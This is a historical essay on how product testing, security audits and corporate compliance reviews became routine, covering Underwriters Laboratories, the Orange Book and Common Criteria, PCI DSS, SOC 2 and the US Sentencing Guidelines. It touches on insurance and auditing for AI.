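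Merrill signed the first test report on 24 March 1894, for an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it neither burned nor absorbed moisture. He confirmed it was fireproof but rejected it as an insulator and as a non-absorbent material. In 1895 his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, began to contribute, which gave Merrill access to hundreds of insurance companies.

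The laboratory published its first standard in 1903 (Brady, *129 Years*). At the time, its findings circulated mainly as reports to insurers and manufacturers. In 1906 Merrill introduced a label that went on the product itself. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* links the label to the theatre fire of 1903 and to Merrill's apparent dismay at how easily companies could sell fire equipment that did not work. To get the label, a manufacturer submitted samples for testing, and a council of outside experts reviewed the findings. Inspectors then visited the factory regularly. UL issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

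Electrical codes gave the label a use beyond insurance. The National Fire Protection Association, where Merrill was secretary-treasurer and later president, put UL's data and conclusions into its codes. Under a 1914 agreement, the association, the National Board and UL continued to prepare installation rules together, while UL alone judged whether a device was suitable. This suited local inspectors, who could check how an electrician had installed a switch but could hardly test the switch on site. The label was also a selling point for shops, and *Engineering Progress* gives its sales value as one reason UL guarded it so carefully.

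UL separated financially from the National Board in 1917. The Board feared being drawn into lawsuits over test results, and Merrill wanted outsiders to stop seeing UL as a tool of the insurers. Manufacturers now paid for their own tests, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". About half the products failed, and manufacturers owed the fee either way.

The insurer's incentive weakened once UL no longer depended on the people who paid for fires, but it did not disappear, because insurers still had a large part in running UL. Many members of the councils that reviewed its findings were underwriters, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938. Makers were also unlikely to take their business to a more lenient laboratory while UL had few rivals.

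Fire insurers had no comparable reason to look for slower harms. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that UL and other fire-prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resisted fire and, by that account, saved many lives. But it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a danger that even an accurate fire test could not have revealed.

### How much of the improvement came from testing?

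Fitch reports that expert inspection reduced insurers' losses, and that cutting back on it risked a disproportionate rise in those losses. He was in a good position to know, but he does not compare inspected boilers with similar uninspected ones. Owners who bought insurance may also have already been more careful.

Railway locomotives are a somewhat better comparison because most of their boilers were uninsured. These boilers exploded far too often until the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, required approval of their design, construction and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable fall in explosions over the next year or two, so boilers could evidently become safer without an insurer. But because the Commission regulated design and inspection together, we can't tell from this fall which mattered more.

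The defect counts are also hard to interpret. Fitch gives 178,992 defects for 1915, of which 22,077, or about 12 per cent, were dangerous, compared with 38 per cent in January 1871. Boilers may have improved, or inspectors may have started to record more minor faults.

Better materials would have reduced boiler explosions in any case, as boilermakers moved from iron to steel plate and later from riveted to welded seams. But testing also led to some design improvements. When Merrill's laboratory criticised several standard fire sprinklers, their manufacturers visited him and began making the changes his reports suggested.

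Inspection helped most clearly by finding faults in equipment already in use. Over the ten years to 1915, inspectors found 184,240 dangerous defects. If only one in a hundred would otherwise have caused an explosion, they prevented more than 1,800 explosions. Testing's contribution to the long decline in accidents is less certain, because materials, design and state rules all changed at about the same time.

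### Opening the market to other laboratories

UL's position eventually became part of federal regulation. In the early 1970s the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to require that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" approve certain equipment. Its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in insurance, as examples, and some provisions accepted only those two. OSHA published a procedure for recognising others in 1973 but never used it.

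Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) recounts how MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, fought OSHA's product testing rules for two decades. The magazine clearly sides with MET, but it quotes OSHA's 1984 admission that the rules had created a "duopoly". MET sued in 1982 and won a settlement. When OSHA still did not act, MET sued again, and a judge ordered the agency to finish its new rule within 120 days.

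OSHA published the rule in the Federal Register (1988) and deleted the two names from 23 provisions. Any laboratory could now apply if it had suitable equipment and staff, inspected factories, handled complaints fairly and was independent of the makers and users of the products it tested. UL did not object to losing its special mention, but one contractors' association did, warning that the public relied on familiar labels.

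The agency expected competition to lower fees and speed up results, though it had no complaint about safety under the old arrangement. It estimated that the testing its rules required was worth $70 million to $100 million a year, of which UL took about $50 million. Fees were such a small part of a product's cost that even a large increase would rarely lead a maker to give up testing, so laboratories had little reason to keep prices down.

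OSHA recognised MET in May 1989 and ETL, a larger competitor, that September. UL and Factory Mutual received automatic recognition for five years, without the restrictions that applied to newcomers. For example, UL could add a test standard immediately, while MET had to wait for approval. OSHA then let the arrangement run past the five years, and MET went to court a third time.

By 1995 more than ten laboratories had recognition, and Compliance Engineering reported lower costs and much faster testing. UL still had at least 80 per cent of the market for certifying electrical appliances and equipment, and well over 90 per cent for components. Rivals had to win over manufacturers whose customers had known the UL mark for almost ninety years. The 1988 rule also kept references to UL's written standards.

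### Insurance for AI

Insurers have so far put more visible effort into excluding AI risks than into testing for them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims from others. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage under product liability cover.

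Insurers have also proposed their own wording for AI exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

It is hard to say how many businesses have lost cover. In April, Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) found that many traditional policies still covered AI losses. In July, Jergler reported that more insurers were filing to use the exclusions, but that their use would not become clear until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) described the exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

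Some firms are trying a model closer to the Hartford company's. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning AI tools, and it assesses a model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Unlike insurers that exclude AI, these firms have a direct reason to want accurate assessments and audits, provided that they or their backers pay the claims.

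A shortage of past claims cannot fully explain insurers' caution about AI, because the Hartford company's founders also had little data. The comparison with boilers fails mainly because AI losses can be correlated, whereas boilers usually exploded at one plant at a time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He is more worried about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. An auditor who misses such a fault may expose the insurer to claims from every customer using the model, while a boiler inspector who misses a crack exposes it to only one claim. The developer may also change the model soon after the audit, while a boiler stays much the same between annual inspections.

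Exclusions could still create demand for testing. In Chicago, the insurers' threat to refuse cover helped bring Merrill to the fair, whose organisers needed insurance and knew they might not get it. Many businesses using AI, by contrast, may not know that their cover has changed. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought a separate AI policy. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap. If she is right, though, few of those without a separate policy have yet had to show an insurer a test result for the AI they use.

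## How did security auditing become routine?

Fire insurers wanted electrical equipment tested because they paid for fire damage. Computer security had no comparable payer in its early years. The US Defense Department was the first large customer to ask for tested computers, and it wrote its own criteria and examined products itself. Ordinary businesses began undergoing security audits later, through contracts with card networks and with one another. Those audits were less demanding than the department's higher ratings but reached many more firms.

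The Defense Department's problem began when computers started to serve many users at once. Before that, the armed forces processed classified work on machines in locked vaults. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally ran classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to process classified data on a mainframe that people without security clearance also used. A department task force had just concluded that no existing technology could do this safely.

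At first the Defense Department paid contractors to build secure systems for it. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, computer companies would build ordinary commercial products to meet them, and government staff would check the results. Lipner, who worked on the early Air Force projects, cannot establish exactly why Walker changed course, but notes that computer companies disliked this plan less than building to government specifications. In 1981 the department set up what became the National Computer Security Center, inside the National Security Agency (NSA), to do the evaluations.

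### The Orange Book's classes

The centre published its criteria in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which almost everyone called the Orange Book, after its cover. Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist and one of the book's authors, describes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* how they argued over its structure. A report from MITRE, a research contractor, proposed that developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not compare competing technical ideas, so they needed a short, ordered scale. Schell won, and the authors borrowed the style of bond ratings, with letters for divisions and numbers for classes.

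Each class kept the requirements of the one below it and added more. The counts in this table sum Lipner's yearly figures and include evaluations of later versions of the same product.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed every higher class | not listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to data | 1 |
| C2 | Control and accountability for each individual user, with a log of security events | 32 |
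| B1 | Labels on data, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A simple, tamper-resistant security core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design matches the security policy | 4 |

The largest step was from C2 to B1. A C2 system uses discretionary access control, which means the owner of a file decides who may read it. But if an officer with Top Secret clearance runs a program that contains hidden hostile code, the program has the officer's permissions and can copy a Top Secret file into one that a colleague with lower clearance can open. A B1 system uses mandatory access control, which attaches a label to each file and prevents the program from writing Top Secret data into a less secret file, even if the officer's permissions would allow it.

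Class B2 also dealt with covert channels, in which programs communicate through something not designed for messages. A program with access to secrets could repeatedly fill and clear the disk. Another program, without that access, could try to save a file each second and read "disk full" as a one and success as a zero.

The Orange Book's writers expected companies to get existing products through C2 quickly, add labels for B1, which they nicknamed "training wheels", and then begin serious work on B2 and above. They dropped a planned class A2 because it would have required proof that the program code itself was correct, and nobody yet knew how to provide that.

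The department made the Orange Book an official standard in December 1985, after a long effort to persuade its services and agencies to accept it. By then the centre had evaluated products and found mistakes in the criteria. According to Schaefer, the centre's managers decided not to correct them because reopening the wording could have delayed approval. He calls defending criteria he knew were flawed "a painful and bitter pill".

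### Evaluation by a single centre

The centre charged vendors no fee, but evaluation was still expensive. Most vendors employed at least one person to work only on product security and evaluation. The Orange Book required fairly little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more because they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired staff and contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own engineers did not use.

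Vendors also found ratings hard to predict. A 1982 draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of a C2 product, but the centre rated it only C1 when it evaluated the product in 1984. Schaefer blames a gap in RACF's audit log, while Lipner recalls that RACF did not guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM had thought this protection would slow its machines too much, although a competing product included it and earned a C2.

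Many disputes were about wording. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files, but vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a communication channel between two programs counted. The authors could not settle such questions, because they discovered that they had meant different things by the same terms. So the centre began issuing formal interpretations, which evaluators treated like case law. Each took weeks, months or even years of proposals, comments and revisions, and in the meantime the vendor had to guess which design would pass. Interpretations also tended to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep".

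*System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2008), reports that an evaluation typically took two or three years, by which time the product was one or two generations behind the market. Schaefer remembers vendors cancelling projects because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. The centre eventually created a procedure for carrying a rating over to new versions, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to apply the procedure to ratings of B2 and above.

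The centre had too few people for the task. Experienced engineers preferred building systems to checking other people's, so the centre hired recent graduates, and vendors complained that these evaluators knew less than the developers they were judging. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 report on computer security, records about five completed evaluations a year by 1990. That October, the centre's list held 20 ratings, only three of them for B2 or above.

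Even with a finished rating, a buyer could know little about how secure the system was in use. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that none of the rated computers had been evaluated with its network software. Connecting one to a network, as many customers planned to do, therefore voided its rating.

### What the government bought

Vendors expected sales in return for this effort. The centre would publish a list of evaluated products, procurement officers would require a class from the list, and a large government market would repay the cost of development. The government kept this promise much better for C2 than for the higher classes.

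A committee of the National Academies examined 30 federal requests for bids from 1989, ten from defence organisations and twenty from civilian agencies. Five had no security requirements. Thirteen, including five from defence organisations, cited standards from the centre or NIST, but three of those five defence requests did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample is small, but it fits the vendors' complaint that agencies bought whatever was available and compatible with their existing machines. The Air Force adopted a Sybase database that had been designed for B1 before the centre had finished the criteria for judging databases.

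Requiring a high class could also rule out competition. Once Honeywell's Multics became the only operating system rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 or its equivalent, because only one company could have won the contract. Other officials asked for far more security than they needed. Schaefer recalls contracts that demanded A1 products for rooms where everyone already had clearance for nearly all the data, and one that demanded A2, a class that did not exist. He could not persuade most of the centre's own managers to use anything on its list.

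In 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked fairly well. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, and agencies then had difficulty buying one without the rating. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to a peak of 17 in 1994. But companies lost interest in the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 because it thought the market was too small, and IBM gave away a B2 operating system it no longer wanted to sell.

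### Why the department gave up the scheme

Lipner and Schaefer disagree about what went wrong. Schaefer still thinks seven fixed classes were the right design. In his view, slow, overcautious evaluation, vague definitions and a shortage of experienced people drove vendors away. Lipner puts more weight on customers, who did not want what the higher classes offered. Government was too small a part of the market to change how companies built their products, and by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls.

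Lipner's explanation fits the evidence better. Faster evaluation would have helped Digital Equipment, but it would not have created buyers. Users who had mandatory controls found them awkward. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system that strictly followed the standard mathematical model was almost unusable, and the exceptions that made it usable weakened the guarantee. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to transactions than about secrecy, and a product with extra protection against such changes earned no credit under the Orange Book. Schaefer's complaints better explain why the vendors who tried found the process so costly.

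The centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so European governments developed their own criteria. Companies that sold in both the United States and Europe then had to go through evaluation twice, so in the 1990s governments agreed to replace the scheme with a joint one, the Common Criteria. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's costs probably outweighed its benefits. He credits it with making vendors take security more seriously, but leaves open whether they would have added the C2 features anyway.

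### The Common Criteria and its laboratories

The Common Criteria replaced the fixed classes with something close to the menu that Schell had opposed. Anyone can write a protection profile, a document that sets out the threats a type of product should resist and the protection it needs. The evaluation assurance level determines how rigorously the evaluator checks the product, from level 1, which requires only functional testing, to level 7, which requires a formally verified design. Commercial products rarely go above level 4. By around 2014, 17 countries were conducting these evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

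Profiles that specify the same evaluation level can differ widely in how well they address real attacks. Anderson compares three that all specified a slightly strengthened level 4. One, for German health workers' smartcards, contained a detailed analysis of physical tampering and other attacks. Another, for cash machines, omitted many problems that experts had already documented. The third, also for smartcards, concentrated on keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not depend on knowing it.

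Who did the evaluations and who paid for them also changed. Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under the Common Criteria, as in the earlier European scheme, a commercial laboratory does all but the highest-level evaluations, and the vendor chooses and pays it. Anderson objects that this encourages evaluator shopping, in which a vendor looks for the laboratory most likely to give a favourable result. A laboratory that asks too many questions therefore loses business. Governments were meant to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and withdrawing the licences of bad ones. Anderson and Fuloria wrote in *Certification and Evaluation* that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had passed.

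Anderson's clearest case concerns the digital tachograph, which records lorry drivers' hours. Britain and Germany thought the French design was insecure. French officials wrote a lenient protection profile and took it to a British laboratory that specialised in army software and knew nothing about smartcards, which the design relied on. The laboratory approved it. The British government then had to either accept the design or publicly question one of its own licensed laboratories, and it accepted.

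Card terminals are another case. In a protection profile, the banking industry claimed that tampering with a keypad where shoppers enter their PINs would cost at least $25,000. Researchers found they could easily defeat the two most common models. The British agency responsible for the laboratories said the devices had been "evaluated" but never formally "certified", so they were not its concern. The banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name confidential. Visa, which had also approved the devices, refused to withdraw its approval.

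These cases show that lenient evaluations happened, but not how often. Anderson acknowledges that people called him in only when something had gone wrong. Not all his complaints stem from vendors paying for evaluations. Laboratories evaluated Windows as a workstation with no network connection, a setup hardly anyone used, but the Orange Book's government evaluators had also left out networks. In another case, a licensed laboratory praised a British encryption product that had failed in a health service trial and criticised a Danish one that had worked. Britain's signals intelligence agency, which licensed the laboratory, favoured the British product, and a different way of paying for evaluations would not have removed that pressure.

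Vendors still found the process slow and expensive. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, quotes a specialist named Smith, who believed that evaluation made products more secure but that companies had to ask whether the improvement was worth the money. Lipner is more pessimistic about the benefit. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products held up no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria announced that it would now test only specific features, because broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

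### Penetration testing becomes a service

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a product as an attacker would, rather than check it against a list. A Defense Department task force had recommended regular penetration tests in 1970, some of them by outsiders. During the 1970s, "tiger teams" of government and contract researchers attacked one operating system after another and almost always got in. The teams did this partly to frighten officials into paying for security research.

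One team came from the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California research company where Schaefer worked. In 1972 and 1973, the team worked with IBM to examine IBM's VM/370 operating system and gained full control of it. Two team leaders turned their approach into a general procedure, the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, in which testers study a system's design to predict where flaws are likely and then try to confirm them. SDC's Clark Weissman began selling such studies to clients.

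He hoped clients would pay to have their systems rebuilt. Many did not believe the findings until they watched a remote user take over their machine, and some decided that nobody would bother with such an elaborate attack. Most wanted only quick repairs, which usually introduced new flaws and made the next break-in easier. No single client could afford to fix a vendor's operating system, and clients forbade SDC to reveal the flaws to anyone else.

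Vendors advertised when a tiger team failed to break in. Schaefer points out that a failed attempt may only show that the team lacked time or imagination, since a new team could generally break into the same system within a couple of weeks. Even a penetration test that finds no flaws cannot prove that none exist. For testing to become routine, customers needed a reason to buy it every year, whether or not they expected it to find flaws.

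### The card networks' standard

Card networks gave businesses a reason to audit their security regularly. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other networks combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve main requirements include protecting stored card numbers, restricting who can see them and testing security regularly. The full standard requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the system.

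Contracts, rather than any general law, oblige merchants to comply. A card network's rules bind the banks that process card payments, and each bank writes the requirements into its agreements with merchants. If card data leaks, the network can penalise the bank, which can pass the cost on to the merchant. A merchant that refuses to comply could eventually lose the ability to take cards.

How closely a merchant is checked depends on its size. The largest need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by a company that the industry's standards council has approved. Small merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. Merchants who need an assessor choose and pay their own, as vendors do under the Common Criteria, and have the same reason to prefer a lenient one. Fraud damages the card networks' business, so they have a stronger reason than a government licensing office to care about the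 result. But Visa's response to the faulty keypads suggests that this does not always make them strict.

### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Accountants brought security auditing to companies that don't handle payment cards. They began with a problem in financial auditing. If a manufacturer pays an outside firm to run its payroll, the manufacturer's auditor needs to know whether the firm's figures are reliable. Without a shared report, the auditors of a hundred clients might all have to visit the same firm. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one accountant examine the firm's controls and write a report for all the clients' auditors.

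Demand for SAS 70 reports grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers of listed American companies report on their controls over financial reporting. Data centres and software hosts then began showing the reports to customers as evidence of security. Some advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the standard offered no certification and listed no security requirements. The audited firm chose its own control objectives, so a report could be accurate and still omit what a customer most wanted to know.

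In 2011 the institute replaced these reports with a family of reports now called System and Organization Controls (SOC). SOC 1 kept the original purpose of supporting financial audits, and SOC 2 was for customers concerned about security. SOC 2 has common criteria for security, and a firm can add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The firm still designs its own controls, but the accountant now judges them against published criteria.

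SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a software company's policy is to cancel the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether this control is suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether it worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor might take 25 departures from that period, compare each leaving date with the date the account closed, and list any late closures as exceptions.

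A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence, but it has limits. If 5 per cent of a large company's cancellations were late, a random sample of 25 would contain no late ones about 28 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). The report also covers a period that has already ended. Neither type of report shows that a skilled attacker would fail to get in, because the auditor checks the company's controls but does not attack its systems.

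SOC 2 spreads mainly through customers' questionnaires. Suppose a bank is considering a payroll software company and sends it 200 questions about security. The company has 80 customers, and if each sends a similar list every year that takes ten hours to answer, its staff will spend 800 hours a year on them. If preparing for one audit takes 400 hours, the audit saves staff time once more than 40 customers accept the report in place of their own questions. The bank's staff also save time. Before long, customers start their questionnaires by requesting the SOC 2 report, and a company without one may lose the sale.

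The requirement then spreads to the payroll company's suppliers. SOC 2's criteria cover how a firm manages risks from its suppliers, so the payroll company needs evidence about its hosting provider and the firm that runs its customer support software. The easiest evidence to collect is their SOC 2 reports. The support software firm, which has never dealt with the bank, now has a reason to commission an audit and to question its own suppliers. A report can also exclude a supplier's controls, in which case a careful customer has to obtain the supplier's report separately.

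Companies that sell access to AI models receive the same questionnaires and can answer them with the same reports. Unlike safety evaluations, these reports do not assess how the model behaves. A SOC 2 auditor can check who has access to customers' conversations, but the report does not cover whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### Are audited firms breached less often?

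The evidence is limited, and the most direct comparison concerns websites. Anderson and Fuloria report that in 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman examined sites carrying a seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme that vouched for how sites treated their visitors. Certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious, for instance by trying to install spyware. The likely reason is that dishonest operators had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and buying a seal cost them less than changing their behaviour. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that a certificate is informative only if a good firm can get it more cheaply than a bad one. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is much harder to obtain than TRUSTe's seal was, so the result does not transfer directly.

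Verizon's findings on payment card breaches don't establish that complying with PCI DSS prevents them. Verizon, which investigates such breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years had been fully compliant at the time. But investigators who know that a break-in happened will look until they find how, and the weakness they find will often violate one of the standard's twelve requirements. Interpreting the result would also require a comparison with similar companies that escaped a breach, to see how many would have passed an equally close inspection.

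A compliant verdict issued before a breach is a fairer test of the audit, because the assessor does not yet know what will happen. The retailer Target said it had been certified as meeting the card standard in September 2013. That November, attackers broke into its payment systems and stole details of about 40 million cards. One case cannot establish how often audits fail, but it shows that an assessment can miss a weakness that matters within weeks, or come too early to catch it.

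The spread of SOC 2 and PCI DSS is good evidence that customers want audit reports, but it does little to show that the audits prevent break-ins. Firms that volunteer for audits may already be more careful than other firms, or may have more to hide, and no one has yet separated these differences from the effect of the audit itself. A better study would follow similar firms over several years, including some that had to get an audit because a large customer began to demand one.

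### Why contracts reached further

The Defense Department also worked through contracts, since procurement officers could require a security class in a purchase, but it often needed the computer more than the rating. Anderson notes that a million government computer users could not impose their wishes on 500 million users of Windows and Office. Computer vendors therefore had bargaining power over the Department that a merchant lacks with Visa, because the merchant's customers expect to pay by card. Similarly, a small software company can rarely persuade a bank to buy its product without an audit report.

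Capacity also mattered. At five evaluations a year, the centre would have needed 20 years to evaluate 100 products once, and most would have left the market by then. Accounting firms and card assessors can hire more staff when demand rises, because the firms they examine pay them. This creates the conflict of interest Anderson describes, but it avoids a backlog. A yearly audit of a company's practices is also better suited to changing products, since the company can update its software without losing a rating.

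PCI DSS and SOC 2 assessments became routine because customers or business partners asked for them every year. Private laboratories and vendors' fees were not enough by themselves. The Common Criteria had both, but it caught on mainly in specialised markets such as smartcards, where an official certificate helped to make a sale or shift liability onto someone else.

SOC 2 audits were also easier to pass than Orange Book evaluations. A SOC 2 auditor can list several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, and the company can show customers that report while it fixes the problems. Under the Orange Book, RACF missed its expected class because IBM failed to meet one requirement. Flexibility probably helped SOC 2 to last, as it helped NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, though it also makes the framework a doubtful basis for a safe harbour.

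The Orange Book's record supports this explanation. The same government centre ran every evaluation, so differences between the classes cannot be due to whether a scheme was public or private. Of the 76 evaluations, 61 were for B1 or below, which a vendor could reach by adding features to an existing product. The other 15 were for classes that required a company to design its system around security from the start.

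## How did legal review become routine?

In a legal review, lawyers check whether an act is lawful before a firm or state carries it out. This happens earlier than a security audit, which examines controls that a company already has. A company's lawyers might read a contract with a hospital before anyone signs it, and a defence ministry's lawyers might study a new artillery shell before the army buys it.

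In large American companies, legal review is usually part of a compliance programme, which combines rules, training, checks and reporting lines to try to keep employees within the law. These programmes became routine after 1991, although no general law required them. Most countries have had to carry out legal reviews of new weapons under a treaty for decades, but few have shown that they do so regularly.

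### Programmes that followed scandals

Companies first adopted compliance programmes in response to wrongdoing that had already come to light. *Caremark in the Arc of Compliance History* (McGreal, 2018) starts with the makers of heavy electrical equipment, who fixed prices and rigged bids in the 1950s. After criminal convictions and a few short prison terms, the industry introduced measures to prevent a repeat. In the 1970s, more than 400 companies disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, under an amnesty, bribes they had paid abroad. Congress then made bribing foreign officials a crime, and companies wrote rules against it. Scandals over insider trading and defence contracts had similar results in the 1980s.

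Directors had little legal reason to act sooner. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders of one of the equipment makers sued its directors for failing to look for price-fixing. The Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ruled for the directors. It held that they could trust their employees until something aroused suspicion, and did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage". Allis-Chalmers had accepted a federal order over alleged price-fixing and bid-rigging in 1937, but the court did not treat it as a warning, because only three of the current directors knew about it and they believed the company had settled just to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

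### The Sentencing Guidelines

The first general incentive to act in advance came from criminal sentencing. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to make federal sentences more consistent. Senators had also complained in a report that white-collar offenders could treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

The Commission took seven years to produce guidelines for organisations. Its 1986 draft offered two approaches, one based on the organisation's blame and ability to pay, the other on the harm done and the chance of detection. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history by the Commission's staff, traces the idea of a lighter penalty for firms with compliance programmes to hearings held after July 1988. The National Association of Manufacturers, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Bar Association and companies' chief lawyers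 later testified about what a good programme should contain, so potential defendants helped to write the test that judges would apply to them.

The guidelines took effect in November 1991. In the current version, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), an organisation with an effective programme must do at least the following:

1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
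2. Have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior manager who is responsible for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. Make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority.
4. Train directors, managers, employees and, where appropriate, agents.
5. Monitor and audit compliance, evaluate the programme periodically, and let people report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
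6. Reward compliance, and discipline those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them.
7. Respond to any crime it detects and try to prevent another, changing the programme if necessary.

The organisation must also periodically assess which crimes its business makes likely. In the guidelines' example, a company whose sales staff can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing. Allis-Chalmers would have needed such procedures whether or not its directors suspected anything.

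In 2004 the Commission moved the criteria from the commentary into a separate guideline. It also specified the board's duties, required training and told organisations to promote an ethical culture.

The criteria don't require an outside audit or a certificate. A judge applies them after a conviction, so most companies that follow them never learn whether their programme would have passed. The guidelines still help common practices spread. A company that ignores applicable industry practice is less likely to persuade a judge that its programme is effective. Under the guidelines, a large organisation should also encourage its smaller business partners, where appropriate, to have programmes.

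### What the credit is worth

The judge first sets a base fine, which is the highest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the organisation's gain from the offence, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 and drops by 3 points if the organisation had an effective programme. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and multiplying the base fine by each gives the range for the fine.

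The table shows four hypothetical companies, each with a base fine of $10 million and no adjustments other than those listed.

| Company | Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective programme | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Effective programme, and the company promptly reported the offence, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
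| No effective programme, at least 5,000 employees, and a senior executive took part | 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20 million to $40 million |

The programme alone cuts the fine range by 60 per cent. The judge then adds to the fine any gain from the offence that the company has not given up in other ways, such as by compensating victims. A company loses this reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence, and usually loses it if a senior manager took part in, condoned or deliberately ignored the offence. Since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to consider the guidelines but not follow them.

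Grilli and colleagues count 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between the 1992 and 2021 fiscal years, and only 11 of them got a reduction for an effective compliance programme. The rules for setting fines do not cover environmental crimes, which made up 24 per cent of the cases.

A reduced fine can therefore explain only part of the programmes' popularity. A programme may help a company more before sentencing, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Sentencing statistics do not include the cases they decline. In 2012, for example, the Department of Justice declined to prosecute the bank Morgan Stanley after one of its managing directors evaded its controls against foreign bribery. McGreal notes that the department considered the controls adequate.

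### Directors and the Caremark decision

The guidelines soon influenced a different area of law. Allen (1996), the judge who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, used them in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* to help decide what directors owe their shareholders.

Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. It paid doctors for advice and research, and some of those doctors prescribed or recommended its products. Federal law prohibited payments for referring patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. It did not prohibit consulting contracts, and courts had rarely had to distinguish them from payments for referrals.

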